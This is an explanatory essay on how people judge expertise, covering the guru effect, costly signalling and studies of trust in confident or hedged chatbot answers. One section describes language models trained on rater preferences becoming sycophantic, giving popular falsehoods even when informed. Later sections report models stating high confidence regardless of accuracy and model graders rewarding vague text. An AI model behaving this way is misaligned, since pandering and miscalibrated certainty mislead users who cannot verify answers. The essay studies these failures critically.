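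### Overconfidence or faulty reasoning

The students might have failed because they misjudged their own knowledge, or because they did not see what the Charlatan's method implied. Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023), in *'Identify the Expert'*, tried to separate these explanations in an online experiment with 600 people, representative of England and Wales in age and sex. The task was simpler, with ten questions that each had two possible answers. The Expert was always right, and the "Populist", who gave the most popular answers from a British pilot study, was right on four. Everyone knew how both advisers worked. Choosing the Expert earned £3.15 and choosing the Populist £1.05.

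In one group of 200, who saw only their own answers and the advisers' answers, 32.5% chose the Expert. In a second group, who also learned how many questions they had answered correctly, 42% did. The difference is barely statistically significant.

Participants who knew how many questions they had answered correctly should have been able to identify the Expert easily, unless they had agreed equally often with both advisers. The Expert is always right, so a participant who got four questions right must have agreed with the Expert exactly four times. If she agreed with one adviser four times and the other eight times, the first is the Expert. Yet only 46% of the people in the second group who could have identified the Expert this way chose correctly.

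A third group did the same exercise with a stranger's answers and score, so choosing the Expert did not mean admitting that their own answers were wrong. Only 34% chose the Expert, so wounded pride does not seem to explain the mistake. Many people apparently took agreement as a sign of expertise even when the answers were not their own and they had the information to see that agreement suggested a lack of expertise.

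In the first group, however, overconfidence could explain most of the errors. On one question, participants' stated confidence averaged above 80%, although fewer than 30% got it right. Across the three groups, 46% of participants were more confident on average in their wrong answers than in their right ones. If people in the first group had applied Bayes' rule to their stated confidence, they would have chosen the Expert in only 28.5% of cases, less often than they actually did. They could therefore reason correctly from what they believed and still choose the Populist. Better reasoning would have helped in the second and third groups, where participants could have used the scores to identify the Expert despite their mistaken beliefs.

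The experiments made it hard for the public to identify the informed adviser, because popular answers about economic policy are often wrong and participants could not see the advisers' credentials, arguments or manner. On subjects where popular opinion is usually right, choosing the adviser who shares one's views would work much better.

The experiments also expose a weakness in Hörner and Onuchic's model. In the model, the judge's estimate may be inaccurate, but it is not biased towards any particular mistake, and a true answer always looks plausible to her. The participants shared misconceptions, so the truth could look less plausible to them than the popular error. Most of them also failed to allow for the charlatan's behaviour, even after the experimenters had explained it.

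### When training rewards agreement

A rater comparing two chatbots may make the same mistake. If raters chose as the first online group did, the populist would win two out of three comparisons, and a developer who trained a model on those choices would teach it to repeat popular errors. The figures do not apply directly to raters, because participants chose an adviser for ten questions at once instead of comparing single answers, and a good rater may be able to look things up.

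Still, records of raters' choices show a similar pattern. According to Hörner and Onuchic, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2024) found that human preference data favour answers that match users' beliefs. Training a language model to score well with a reward model built from such data sometimes makes the language model more sycophantic and less truthful. A 2025 survey of hallucination research by Lei Huang and colleagues accordingly names training on human feedback as one possible source of false answers.

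People respond to similar incentives in the same way. Michael Thaler's earlier experiment found that people trust politically congenial messages too much. In 2025, he studied the senders of such messages and found that rewarding them for seeming truthful can make them less honest, leading them to send false reports that match what the receiver wants to believe for political reasons.

Hörner and Onuchic's theory fits some of this, since several of its variants predict that ungrounded systems will invent sycophantic answers. It fits less well with a system that has the right answer but gives a more agreeable one, because the grounded system never does that in the equilibrium they select. A developer could test this by asking a trained model questions that many users get wrong, and giving it the relevant document only half the time. If false but popular answers appeared only when the document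 was missing, the theory would have passed a demanding test. If they also appeared when the model had the document, the raters' choices would have taught it to pander even when informed.

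## The guru effect: when obscurity is taken for depth

The charlatans and populists in those experiments gave plain answers, and people trusted them because the answers were popular. People can also come to trust an advisor they do not understand. Readers normally think less of an author whose writing is obscure, yet some philosophers and spiritual teachers have devoted followers who could not explain their teacher's best-known sentences. *The Guru Effect*, by the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (2010), argues that such readers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp".

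His explanation can apply to a guru who is entirely sincere, and even to one who has something deep to say. It also does not assume that the followers are foolish, since it relies mostly on habits that usually serve people well.

### Sperber's argument

A reader can accept a claim for internal reasons, such as an argument she has followed, or for external reasons, such as the authority of the person who made it. Most people have only external reasons for believing that antibiotics cure pneumonia. Nobody has time to check everything, so it makes sense to believe a reputable author before understanding exactly why the author is right.

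The next step comes from a theory of communication that Sperber developed with the linguist Deirdre Wilson. On their account, anyone who speaks to us implies that their words are worth the effort of understanding them. If a speaker makes us work harder than seems necessary, we look for extra meaning. Suppose a man asks whether it is raining and his wife answers, "Take the big umbrella." Her answer takes more effort to understand than "yes", but it also tells him that it is raining hard. In conversation, speakers who demand extra effort usually do convey something extra.

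Suppose a student reads in a famous philosopher's book that "absence is the only form in which the present arrives" (an invented example). She cannot make sense of it. If her cousin had written it in a letter, she would decide that he had expressed himself badly. But because so many people consider the philosopher a great thinker, she concludes that the sentence must mean something difficult that she has not yet worked hard enough to find.

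So she keeps trying. A vague sentence allows many interpretations, and eventually she finds one that strikes her as deep, perhaps that we notice things only once they are gone. She credits the philosopher with this thought, although she did most of the thinking herself. Her opinion of him rises, and she reads his next obscure sentence even more generously.

In the final step, the guru's disciples talk to each other. A disciple impresses the others by finding a subtle interpretation and looks dull or disloyal if he admits to finding nothing, so they compete to find depth. Each hears the others testify that the master is profound. Sperber argues that this can lead to a "runaway phenomenon of overappreciation", in which the guru's reputation keeps rising although nobody has learned anything new about his competence.

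Sperber also draws on *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason asked people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other sets of three. Many proposed only sets that fitted their first guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and became confident of the wrong rule. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Disciples make a similar mistake when they try to work out what the master meant without asking whether he meant anything.

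Giving a difficult author the benefit of the doubt is often right. A physics student who cannot follow a page on quantum mechanics should assume that it makes sense, or she will never learn the subject. But she can soon check her understanding by doing the exercises at the end of the chapter, whereas a philosophy student may never learn whether her interpretation was the one the author intended.

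### Where the reasoning goes wrong

The mistake is easier to see with numbers. Call an author deep if his obscure passages usually contain a real insight, and shallow otherwise. Suppose the student thinks there is a 70% chance that the philosopher is deep, and that deep and shallow authors are equally likely to write obscure passages. An obscure passage is then no evidence either way, so her estimate that he is deep should stay at 70% however many she reads.

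But suppose that whenever she finds a deep interpretation, she counts it as evidence that favours depth by 1.5 to 1. After *n* such interpretations, the philosopher's reputation is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 1.5^n}{0.7 \times 1.5^n + 0.3}$$

This is 78% after one passage, 84% after two and 89% after three. After ten it is above 99%.

The student could be right to count each interpretation this way, but she must also count her failures. If she can find a deep interpretation for 90% of a deep author's passages and only 60% of a shallow author's, each success multiplies the odds that the author is deep by 1.5. She fails with 10% of a deep author's passages and 40% of a shallow author's, so each failure should divide those odds by four. One failure therefore more than cancels three successes. The table shows the result after ten passages if she succeeds at exactly these rates.

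| Author | Passages in which she finds depth | Reputation if she counts failures | Reputation if she ignores failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 9 of 10 | 96% | 99% |
| Shallow | 6 of 10 | 9% | 96% |

A student who counts her failures can tell the two authors apart very well, but if she blames every failure on her own limitations, she ends up admiring both. Readers who refuse to consider that a great thinker may have written badly ignore their failures in this way.

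A reader ingenious enough to find depth in anything has a worse problem. She will find it in all of a shallow author's passages as well as all of a deep one's, so finding it is no evidence that the author is deep. She was looking for depth only because of the philosopher's reputation, so finding it cannot be a reason to raise that reputation. If she raises it anyway, she makes the same mistake Ann and Bob would have made if they had used their opinion about the bypass to support itself.

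Disciples' testimony has a similar weakness. Suppose disciples find depth at the student's rates, but half of those who find nothing claim otherwise. They will then praise 95% of a deep author's passages and 80% of a shallow author's, so one disciple's praise favours depth by only about 1.2 to 1. If everyone who finds nothing claims otherwise, praise is no evidence of depth. A newcomer who hears ten disciples praise the master, and assumes they are independent and honest, will go from 70% to over 99% confident that the master is deep. The newcomer is also unlikely to meet the readers who found nothing and moved on.

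### Whether obscurity is really neutral

The calculation assumed that deep and shallow authors are equally likely to be obscure, which may be false because difficult ideas are hard to put simply. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, cites a study in which students who used more long words in class assignments tended to have higher exam grades. He also cites research that people use bigger words when they feel insecure. Obscurity could therefore be weak evidence for or against depth, depending on the field.

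Some authors are also deliberately obscure to impress readers. Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted that they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Nearly two-thirds had used a thesaurus to do this. Suppose 40% of deep authors and 20% of shallow ones in some field are obscure. Knowing that an author is obscure then doubles the odds that the author is deep. If readers notice this and start to admire obscurity, shallow authors have a reason to imitate it. Once 40% of shallow authors are obscure as well, obscurity is no longer evidence of depth.

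Obscurity is easy to imitate because an obscure sentence takes little effort to write and leaves readers to work out most of its meaning. It is therefore a poor costly signal of competence. Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, mention a theory that incomprehensible religious language is nevertheless a costly signal, because mastering it shows commitment and intellectual capacity to other believers. Even if that is right, mastering the language shows that a speaker is devoted and perhaps clever, but not that what the speaker says is true.

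Obscurity also protects an author from being found out. In Davies's model, experts could hide behind simple advice because its success or failure revealed nothing about them. A prophecy that could mean anything protects its author in a similar way, because no event can prove it wrong.

### Finding depth in nonsense

To test whether people see depth that is not there, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, arranged buzzwords at random into grammatical but meaningless sentences and asked people how profound they were. One sentence from their scale is "Imagination is inside exponential space time events."

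In *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views of Cruz, Rubio*, another group of people rated ten of these sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average was 2.66, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. The same people rated simple statements, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", higher, at 3.16 on average. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ in content as well as clarity, but it provides no evidence that obscurity alone makes a sentence seem deeper.

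People who rated the nonsense highly also tended to rate the simple statements highly (correlation 0.52). *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior* notes correlations of 0.38 and 0.43 between ratings of nonsense and of genuinely profound sentences in Pennycook and colleagues' own studies. People who rate nonsense highly may therefore be generous towards any sentence rather than specially attracted to nonsense. According to University of Bath's *The pseudo, the profound and the pseudo-profound*, Pennycook and colleagues concluded that a bias towards accepting statements as true may be an important part of the explanation. Sperber's account assumes that readers are generous in this way, but also that they are more generous to authors they admire, which ratings of anonymous sentences cannot show.

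Hoogeveen and colleagues showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two meaningless three-sentence passages from a website called the New Age Bullshit Generator, each attributed to an authority. One passage appeared next to a photograph of a man in an old-fashioned suit, standing in front of a blackboard full of equations, who was described as an authority in particle physics. The other appeared with a man in robes and a purple galaxy, and he was described as a spiritual authority. The researchers varied which passage went with which man, so any overall difference in ratings had to come from the source.

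Participants rated the scientist's nonsense 0.70 points more credible than the spiritual leader's on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.60 to 0.79). The scientist was rated higher in all 24 countries, although the researchers had originally expected no overall difference. The gap was 0.83 points when they used only the first passage each person saw, before anyone could compare the two men. Participants also rated the scientist's passage 0.53 points more important.

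Religious participants distinguished less between the two men, mainly because they gave the spiritual leader more credit. An author's credibility therefore also depends on the audience's beliefs.

The results show less clearly how many participants were impressed. Hoogeveen and colleagues report that 76% rated the scientist's passage at or above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 55% for the spiritual leader's. But the median answer was the midpoint, which may have meant "I can't tell", and participants had nothing to gain or lose by their answers. People who cannot judge a statement may be right to rely on their opinion of its source, so preferring the scientist is not in itself a mistake.

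A middling or better score can reveal little about an author. If 76% of readers give a physicist's nonsense such a score, then that score favours insight over nonsense by only about 1.3 to 1, even if every reader gives it to a physicist's real insights. The student who counted each of her interpretations at 1.5 to 1 would be claiming more than this. The comparison is loose, because calling a passage credible is easier than finding a deep meaning in it.

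Sperber's argument also implies that readers will work harder to understand an admired author. Participants spent longer on the scientist's passage, but the researchers describe the difference as very small (medians of 28.3 and 27.0 seconds), and participants remembered its words no better. People may have little reason to search for hidden meaning in a stranger's three sentences in a survey, whereas a disciple might spend years on a book.

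### Varying authority and clarity together

That experiment shows that authority makes obscure words more credible, but authority makes clear words more credible too. Because every participant read nonsense, the experiment could not compare the two effects. To test the guru effect, an experiment needs clear and obscure versions of a text, each attributed to both admired and unknown authors. If Sperber is right, obscurity should reduce the admired author's credibility less than the unknown author's, or even increase it.

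Oppenheimer came close to this design in a small experiment with 39 Stanford students. About half read a published English translation of a paragraph by Descartes, and the rest read a more complex published translation of the same paragraph. He told half of the students that Descartes had written it and the others that the author was anonymous. The students then rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7.

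| | Simpler translation | More complex translation |
|---|---|---|
| Descartes | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Anonymous author | 4.7 | 4.0 |

Attributing the text to Descartes raised its ratings by more than a point and a half. Complexity lowered the ratings in both rows, slightly more for Descartes than for the anonymous author. The guru effect predicts the opposite, but with about ten students in each cell, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the rows. Oppenheimer also points out that the complex translation may simply have been worse.

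His other experiments mostly had similar results. When he replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives in graduate admission essays with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus, 70 students judged the applicants less favourably, and average scores fell from 0.67 to −2.1 on a scale from −7 to 7. When he replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones, the author's average intelligence rating rose from 4.26 to 4.80 among 85 students. In an experiment with 51 students, the average rating of an author's intelligence was 4.04 when the essay was in an ugly italic font and 4.50 when it was not.

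He describes the effect as "extremely robust", but the evidence is weaker than that. He reports the effects of complexity on the admission essays and the Descartes paragraph as statistically significant, but the test statistics (2.46 and 3.65) fall short of the usual thresholds (about 3.1 and 4.1). The results for the abstract and the font are borderline. Four results in the same direction are more convincing than any one of them, provided he did not leave out unsuccessful experiments.

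Oppenheimer's readers also differed from a guru's in that they could usually work out what the text meant. He suggests that he may have got his results only because Stanford students understood the long words and made the effort to reach the content. A reader who does that and finds an ordinary thought knows that the author has wasted her time. The philosophy student cannot conclude this, because she cannot be sure that she has found the thought the author intended.

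The last of Oppenheimer's experiments gives Sperber some indirect support. Oppenheimer printed an admission essay on a printer that was low on toner, which left the text faint and streaky. This time, students rated the author as more intelligent than when the print was clear (5.0 against 4.0), and were more willing to admit the applicant. Oppenheimer's explanation is that they knew why the text was hard to read and overcorrected. If so, readers stop blaming an author for difficulty when they have another explanation for it, and may even give the author too much credit. When the author is famous, readers might explain the difficulty by the depth of the subject or their own ignorance. But the experiment had only 27 students, and low toner is a much more obvious explanation than depth.

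Martin, Summerville and Wickline (2017), in *Persuasion and Pragmatics*, tested Sperber's model directly. In the second of their two experiments, when people had no strong opinion on a subject, they viewed messages about it more favourably if the source was more credible. The difficulty of the text had no significant effect on attitudes. Martin and colleagues conclude that their results fit existing theories of persuasion and do not support the guru effect.

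This non-significant result counts against the idea that difficulty makes a trusted author's message more persuasive, but it does not prove that there is no effect. The experiment also measured attitudes to messages, and a reader could come to think an author profound without agreeing more with the text, especially if she is not sure what it claims.

Health information gives a similar result. *Judging scientific information* (2019) describes two experiments in which people without medical expertise read easier or harder texts from the internet, attributed to more or less credible authors. In the first, 48 undergraduates agreed more strongly and more confidently with claims from the more credible authors. The easier texts had the same effect, whether the author was presented as more or less credible. The second experiment found the same pattern.

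| Experiment | More credible source helped? | Harder text helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer's Descartes paragraph | Yes | No, it lowered ratings |
| Martin and colleagues | Yes, where opinions were weak | No significant effect |
| *Judging scientific information* | Yes | No, it lowered agreement |
| Hoogeveen and colleagues | Yes | Not tested |

The best evidence that incomprehensible content can impress people comes from experiments that Hoogeveen and colleagues cite. In some, irrelevant neuroscience made explanations look better, and in another, a nonsense equation did the same for a piece of research. The effect appeared only among people without much training in neuroscience or mathematics. Replications suggest that a picture of a brain alone may not have this effect.

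Readers associate equations, unlike convoluted sentences, with competent people. Non-experts may therefore be impressed by technical content they do not expect to understand, while still disliking prose that seems needlessly difficult. This is narrower than Sperber's claim, but it fits his idea that readers forgive difficulty when they can see a respectable reason for it.

### Whether people are too vigilant to have gurus

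Mercier (2017) argues in *How Gullible Are We?* that people are not strongly gullible, whereas the guru effect seems to need gullible followers. He reasons that people who easily accepted harmful messages would be badly adapted to a world in which others try to influence them. Reviewing evidence from psychology and social science, he finds that people check messages against what they already believe, adjust their trust to the source's competence and goodwill, and evaluate the arguments they hear.

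Mercier broadly shares Sperber's approach. The two have written together about reasoning, and Mercier's checks are much the same as the vigilance that Sperber and colleagues described in 2010. The question is whether these checks work on a guru.

Most of the checks readers use to evaluate claims fail when the claim is obscure. A reader can reject a claim that conflicts with what she knows, but "absence is the only form in which the present arrives" is too unclear to conflict with anything. She also cannot find a gap in an argument that she cannot follow. She can still check the source, but a guru with a chair at a famous university passes that check. So a reader could be as vigilant as Mercier says and still overestimate a guru, because reputation is the only thing she can check.

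Mercier's argument is stronger for messages that would harm the people who accept them. A student who admires a philosopher has little reason to be careful, because she loses only some time and perhaps the price of a few books, and she may gain friends. If a guru told his followers to stop taking their medicine, they would have much more to lose, and Mercier's account suggests that most of them would look harder for reasons to doubt him.

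Gurus could also have large followings even if most people were vigilant. Suppose a million people open an obscure book, and 98% give up on it and think less of the author. That still leaves 20,000 admirers, who read his other books and recommend them to each other. In an experiment on ordinary readers, obscurity would harm the author's reputation, as it did in Oppenheimer's, even though this author owes his career to it. The averages in these experiments therefore do not rule out a guru effect among the few people who become disciples.

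### What nobody has tested here

Good evidence shows that readers give more credit to the same words when they come from a more credible source. Most of the evidence is against the idea that readers expect more meaning from a more difficult text, at least when they can understand it with some effort. Oppenheimer's experiment with a faint printout suggests that readers can excuse an author for difficulty, but it doesn't show whether the author's reputation is enough to make them do so.

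None of these experiments tested the runaway stage, in which an author's reputation rises after one reading and affects the next. Readers gave their opinion of an author or a message only once, and they could not compare interpretations or hear each other's praise.

An experiment could do this by having people read several passages by one author and asking after each how likely the author is to be a deep thinker. Some participants would read that the author is eminent, and others would read nothing about the author. Within each group, some would get clear passages, some obscure ones and some nonsense. If the loop exists, ratings of an eminent author should rise with each obscure passage, perhaps from 70% to 78% and then 84%, and about as fast with nonsense. Ratings of an unknown author should stay level or fall.

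To test the social part of the effect, the experimenter could show each new group the interpretations that earlier readers wrote. In some groups, readers could win a prize for the interpretation that others found most insightful. The experimenter should also ask all readers privately whether they found any meaning in the text, and compare their private and public answers to see how much they were pretending.

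### Chatbots that are easy to read and hard to check

All these experiments concerned human authors, so applying Sperber's argument to chatbots is an inference. Some steps of the argument carry over better than others.

Obscure wording is unlikely to make users overtrust a chatbot. Chatbots can have authority, because users may have heard that a system passes medical exams, or know that millions of people rely on it, before they ask it anything. But chatbots usually write fluently, so users rarely struggle with their sentences. A user who does not understand an answer can also ask for a simpler one, which the reader of a dead philosopher cannot do.

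A more likely route is an answer that the user understands but cannot check. Suppose a patient asks whether two drugs are safe together, and a chatbot explains in plain English how the liver breaks them down. She follows every sentence but cannot tell whether any of it is true. If part of the answer seems odd, she may trust the system's reputation and decide that she has misunderstood the subject or asked the question badly. Her trust would then keep her from concluding that the chatbot was wrong, much as the philosophy student's trust kept her from concluding that her guru had expressed an idea badly.

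She could then repeat the student's arithmetical mistake. Suppose that a competent system gives a sensible-sounding answer 98% of the time, and an incompetent one 95% of the time. One such answer should then barely change her estimate of whether the system is competent. Even twenty in a row should raise the probability only from 70% to 81%, and that assumes each answer is independent evidence. If she instead treated each answer as 1.5 times as likely to come from a competent system as from an incompetent one, she would be more than 99% sure after ten. She might honestly say that the chatbot had never let her down, although she could not have noticed if it had.

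Fluency may make this worse. The health texts in *Judging scientific information* were more convincing when they were easier to read, even to people who knew the source was less credible. A guru has to overcome the bad impression that difficult prose makes on most readers, but a well-known chatbot can have both a strong reputation and easy prose. This fits the skin-diagnosis experiment by Orson Xu and colleagues, in which plain-language explanations made laypeople less accurate when the AI was wrong. The experiment did not test whether people then thought more highly of the AI, which the guru effect would require.

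The social stage of the guru effect applies less well to chatbots. Disciples of a philosopher argue about the same few texts, whereas each chatbot user gets a different answer, usually in private. Users do share answers that impressed them, and people who see only those will overestimate the system. But users have less reason to compete over how to interpret an answer, since anyone can ask the chatbot to explain it.

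Language models may also be prone to the guru effect when they evaluate text. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on sentences such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." The models overrated how profound these sentences were, and prompting them to reason step by step made no statistical difference. GPT-4's ratings fell below the midpoint and came closer to human ones only when the researchers included some examples in the prompt. Developers sometimes use one language model to grade another's answers, and a grader with this bias would reward vagueness. The models tested are now three years old, and newer ones may rate such sentences more accurately.

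## Confidence, length and citations as signs of competence in AI answers

A patient who cannot check a chatbot's answer about two drugs can still see whether it sounds certain, runs to several paragraphs and cites sources. If a doctor wrote to her like that, she might reasonably conclude that he knew the subject. Whether she can conclude the same about a chatbot depends on how easily an incompetent advisor could have written an answer that looks the same.

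### When a sign separates good advisors from bad ones

The economist Michael Spence worked out in the 1970s when an act can reveal what kind of person performs it. Suppose that looking competent is worth *B* to an advisor, and that some sign of competence costs a competent advisor *c* and an incompetent one *k*. A competent advisor will show the sign only if *B* is greater than *c*. An incompetent one will refrain from showing it only if *B* is less than *k*. The sign therefore separates them only if

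$$c < B < k$$

Keeping a promise of ten years of free repairs might cost a good roofer $1,000 and a bad one $8,000. If customers' trust is worth $5,000 to a roofer, only good roofers will make the promise. If it is worth $10,000, bad roofers will make it too, and customers will learn nothing from it. If the repairs cost both kinds of roofer the same, the promise could not separate them, however much trust was worth.

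A sign that fails this test can still deserve some weight, as long as competent advisors show it more often than incompetent ones.

### Why confidence can cost a person something

Sounding sure takes no effort, but it can be expensive later if the speaker turns out to be wrong. Suppose that competent speakers are right with probability *g* and incompetent ones with probability *b*, that a mistake comes to light with probability *q*, and that a speaker who sounded sure then loses *L*. Confidence separates the two kinds of speaker if

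$$q(1-g)L < B < q(1-b)L$$

For example, suppose that competent surveyors are right 90% of the time and incompetent ones 50%, and that a surveyor loses five times as much when a client discovers her mistake as she gains by sounding sure. A competent surveyor then benefits from sounding sure even if clients discover every mistake. An incompetent one will avoid sounding sure only if clients discover more than 40% of mistakes. If they discover only 20%, every surveyor will sound sure.

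The formula also assumes that incompetent surveyors know they are incompetent. A surveyor who overrates herself sees no risk in sounding sure, so clients can't judge her competence from her confidence, even if every mistake is discovered.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 paper by Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun for the point that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, especially when they have no clear information about accuracy itself. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues studied the credibility of witnesses and concluded, in the title of their 2007 paper, that calibration trumps confidence. If they are right, a witness who is certain of everything and proves wrong about something should lose more credibility than one who had admitted some doubt, because her confidence was badly calibrated. This loss could make confidence a costly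 signal.

### Why confidence costs a chatbot nothing

A long, confident explanation from a language model costs the same fraction of a cent whether the answer is right or wrong. The developer may lose customers if the model makes too many mistakes, but that loss does not make the model's wrong answers sound less sure than its right ones. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models prioritized decisiveness over expressing uncertainty and seldom hedged. It also cites a 2023 study in which models stated an average confidence of 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations, so the figure could not help readers tell good explanations from bad ones.

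However, a sign that takes no effort to give can still be informative. Drivers rightly rely on a fuel gauge because a float in the tank moves the needle. Spence's condition matters when advisors choose their signs in order to impress. If something inside a language model varies with its accuracy, and the developer connects the model's wording to it, users could rely on the wording in the same way. But they would have to know that the connection exists, and training the model to please users could break it.

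### What models know and what their readers can tell

A person can misjudge how often a chatbot is right, or fail to tell which of its answers are right. Suppose it answers 70 questions out of 100 correctly. Someone who gives every answer a 70% chance of being right trusts the chatbot the right amount on average, but cannot tell which 30 answers are wrong. If another person gives each right answer a 99% chance and each wrong one 95%, they trust it far too much, but can tell the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly.

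In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured people's confidence in language models' answers and the models' own confidence. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, and did not show participants these figures.

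In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at spotting mistakes. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Rated by the model's own probabilities | Rated by people reading its explanations |
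|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

The models therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, and most of it did not reach the reader.

The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right and PaLM 2 only 50%. People used to asking easier questions might reasonably have expected better. But this does not explain why they could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, when the models' own probabilities separated them much better on the same questions.

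In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. The 179 participants believed the surer answers and the longer answers more. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones 34.

Longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time when they saw only the answer and a statement such as "I am sure". A language model can write another 80 words about a wrong answer as easily as about a right one. Length might be weak evidence of knowledge in a conversation with a person, because someone who knows little about a subject soon runs out of things to say.

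Other experiments found similar results. *When AI Persuades*, by Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), reports that when participants based their trust on the explanation, they rated their trust in wrong answers at an average of 4.53 out of 7 and in right answers at 4.59. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who judged claims with a model's help had an average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when their judgements were wrong.

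### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also reanalysed their second experiment to estimate what would happen if a model's wording followed its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, with "I am not sure" accompanying low confidence and "I am sure" accompanying high confidence. Compared with participants who had read the default explanations, participants in this subset gave estimates closer to the models' real accuracy and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

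However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Someone who learns that answer C is probably wrong still has to choose between A, B and D, and these participants knew little about the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning would probably help more outside the laboratory, where a patient who distrusts an answer can ask a pharmacist.

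Fregosi and colleagues tested confidence labels on people who could solve some of the problems themselves. Their 184 participants attempted 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After each attempt, they saw advice that they believed came from an AI system, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was scripted to be right on ten puzzles and wrong on ten. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, where it was high for right advice or low for wrong advice. It was misleading on seven and medium on the other five.

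Advice with helpful labels raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points, while advice with misleading labels raised it by only 2. Much of this difference follows from how the researchers defined the two groups of puzzles, because anyone who accepts advice with a high label and rejects advice with a low one will do well when the labels are helpful and badly when they are misleading. The experiment therefore mainly shows that people act on such labels. Overall, the labels were hardly worth acting on, since they correctly indicated whether to accept the advice on 8 of 15 puzzles.

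Low labels did the most harm, because participants who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it when the right answer they were shown had a low label. They usually switched when it had a high label. Participants who had started with the right answer were harder to mislead. They gave it up more often when the wrong advice had a high label, but usually kept it.

Participants also rated advice with helpful labels slightly more useful than advice with misleading ones (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), although nobody had told them which labels were misleading. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may sense when confidence and accuracy do not match. But the difference is small, and it may come from the puzzles themselves, because everyone saw the same ones in the same order. Perceived usefulness differed more between advice labelled high confidence, which averaged 2.48, and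 advice labelled low confidence, which averaged 1.87.

Accurate confidence labels may not always be best. A 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, discussed by Fregosi and colleagues, found that making an AI appear more confident than it is can sometimes improve people's decisions. This could happen if people underreact to the probabilities they see, so that an exaggerated figure moves them about as far as the true one should. But users who found out about the exaggeration would have reason to discount every figure, as audiences do with forecasters they expect to exaggerate.

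### "I'm not sure, but..."

The best-known experiment on hedging is *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer. One group had no AI. The others saw answers attributed to a fictional system but generated by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, with links to sources. The researchers chose the questions so that four of the eight AI answers were right. All participants could search the internet.

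One group saw the original answers. For two other groups, the researchers added a hedge to half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The table shows willingness to use the system on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Willing to use the system |
|---|---|---|---|
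| No AI | 58% | 74% | – |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| AI with general hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and their willingness to use it, and significantly raised their accuracy. General hedges had no significant effect on any of these measures compared with no hedges. Neither kind changed how capable, honest and well-meaning participants thought the system was.

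The group without AI did best, but only because the AI was wrong so often. When the AI was right, its unhedged answers raised people's accuracy from 78% to about 89%. When it was wrong, they lowered it from 65% to 33%. If people reacted the same way to a better system, it would help them overall if more than about 75% of its answers were right.

The result is odd because the hedges contained no information. The researchers added them at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Agreeing with the AI less often would not have helped, because it was right on exactly half of the questions, so participants must have done better by using other information. In the first-person group, they reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, so the hedges seem to have worked as a reminder to check.

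That reminder may have carried over to the other answers. When an answer had no hedge, people in the first-person group were still right 74% of the time, compared with 64% in the group that never saw a hedge. A first-person hedge raised accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. Kim and colleagues treat this last comparison as exploratory. Even with a hedge, people were worse at catching the AI's mistakes than those who had no AI.

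A hedge is also cheap talk, since a system can attach one to every answer. Most participants thought the system hedged because it could not settle the question, but a few suspected it was protecting its credibility or avoiding liability. If every medical answer began with "I'm not sure", the phrase would probably stop prompting users to search the internet. Participants saw only eight questions, so the experiment could not show whether the effect lasts.

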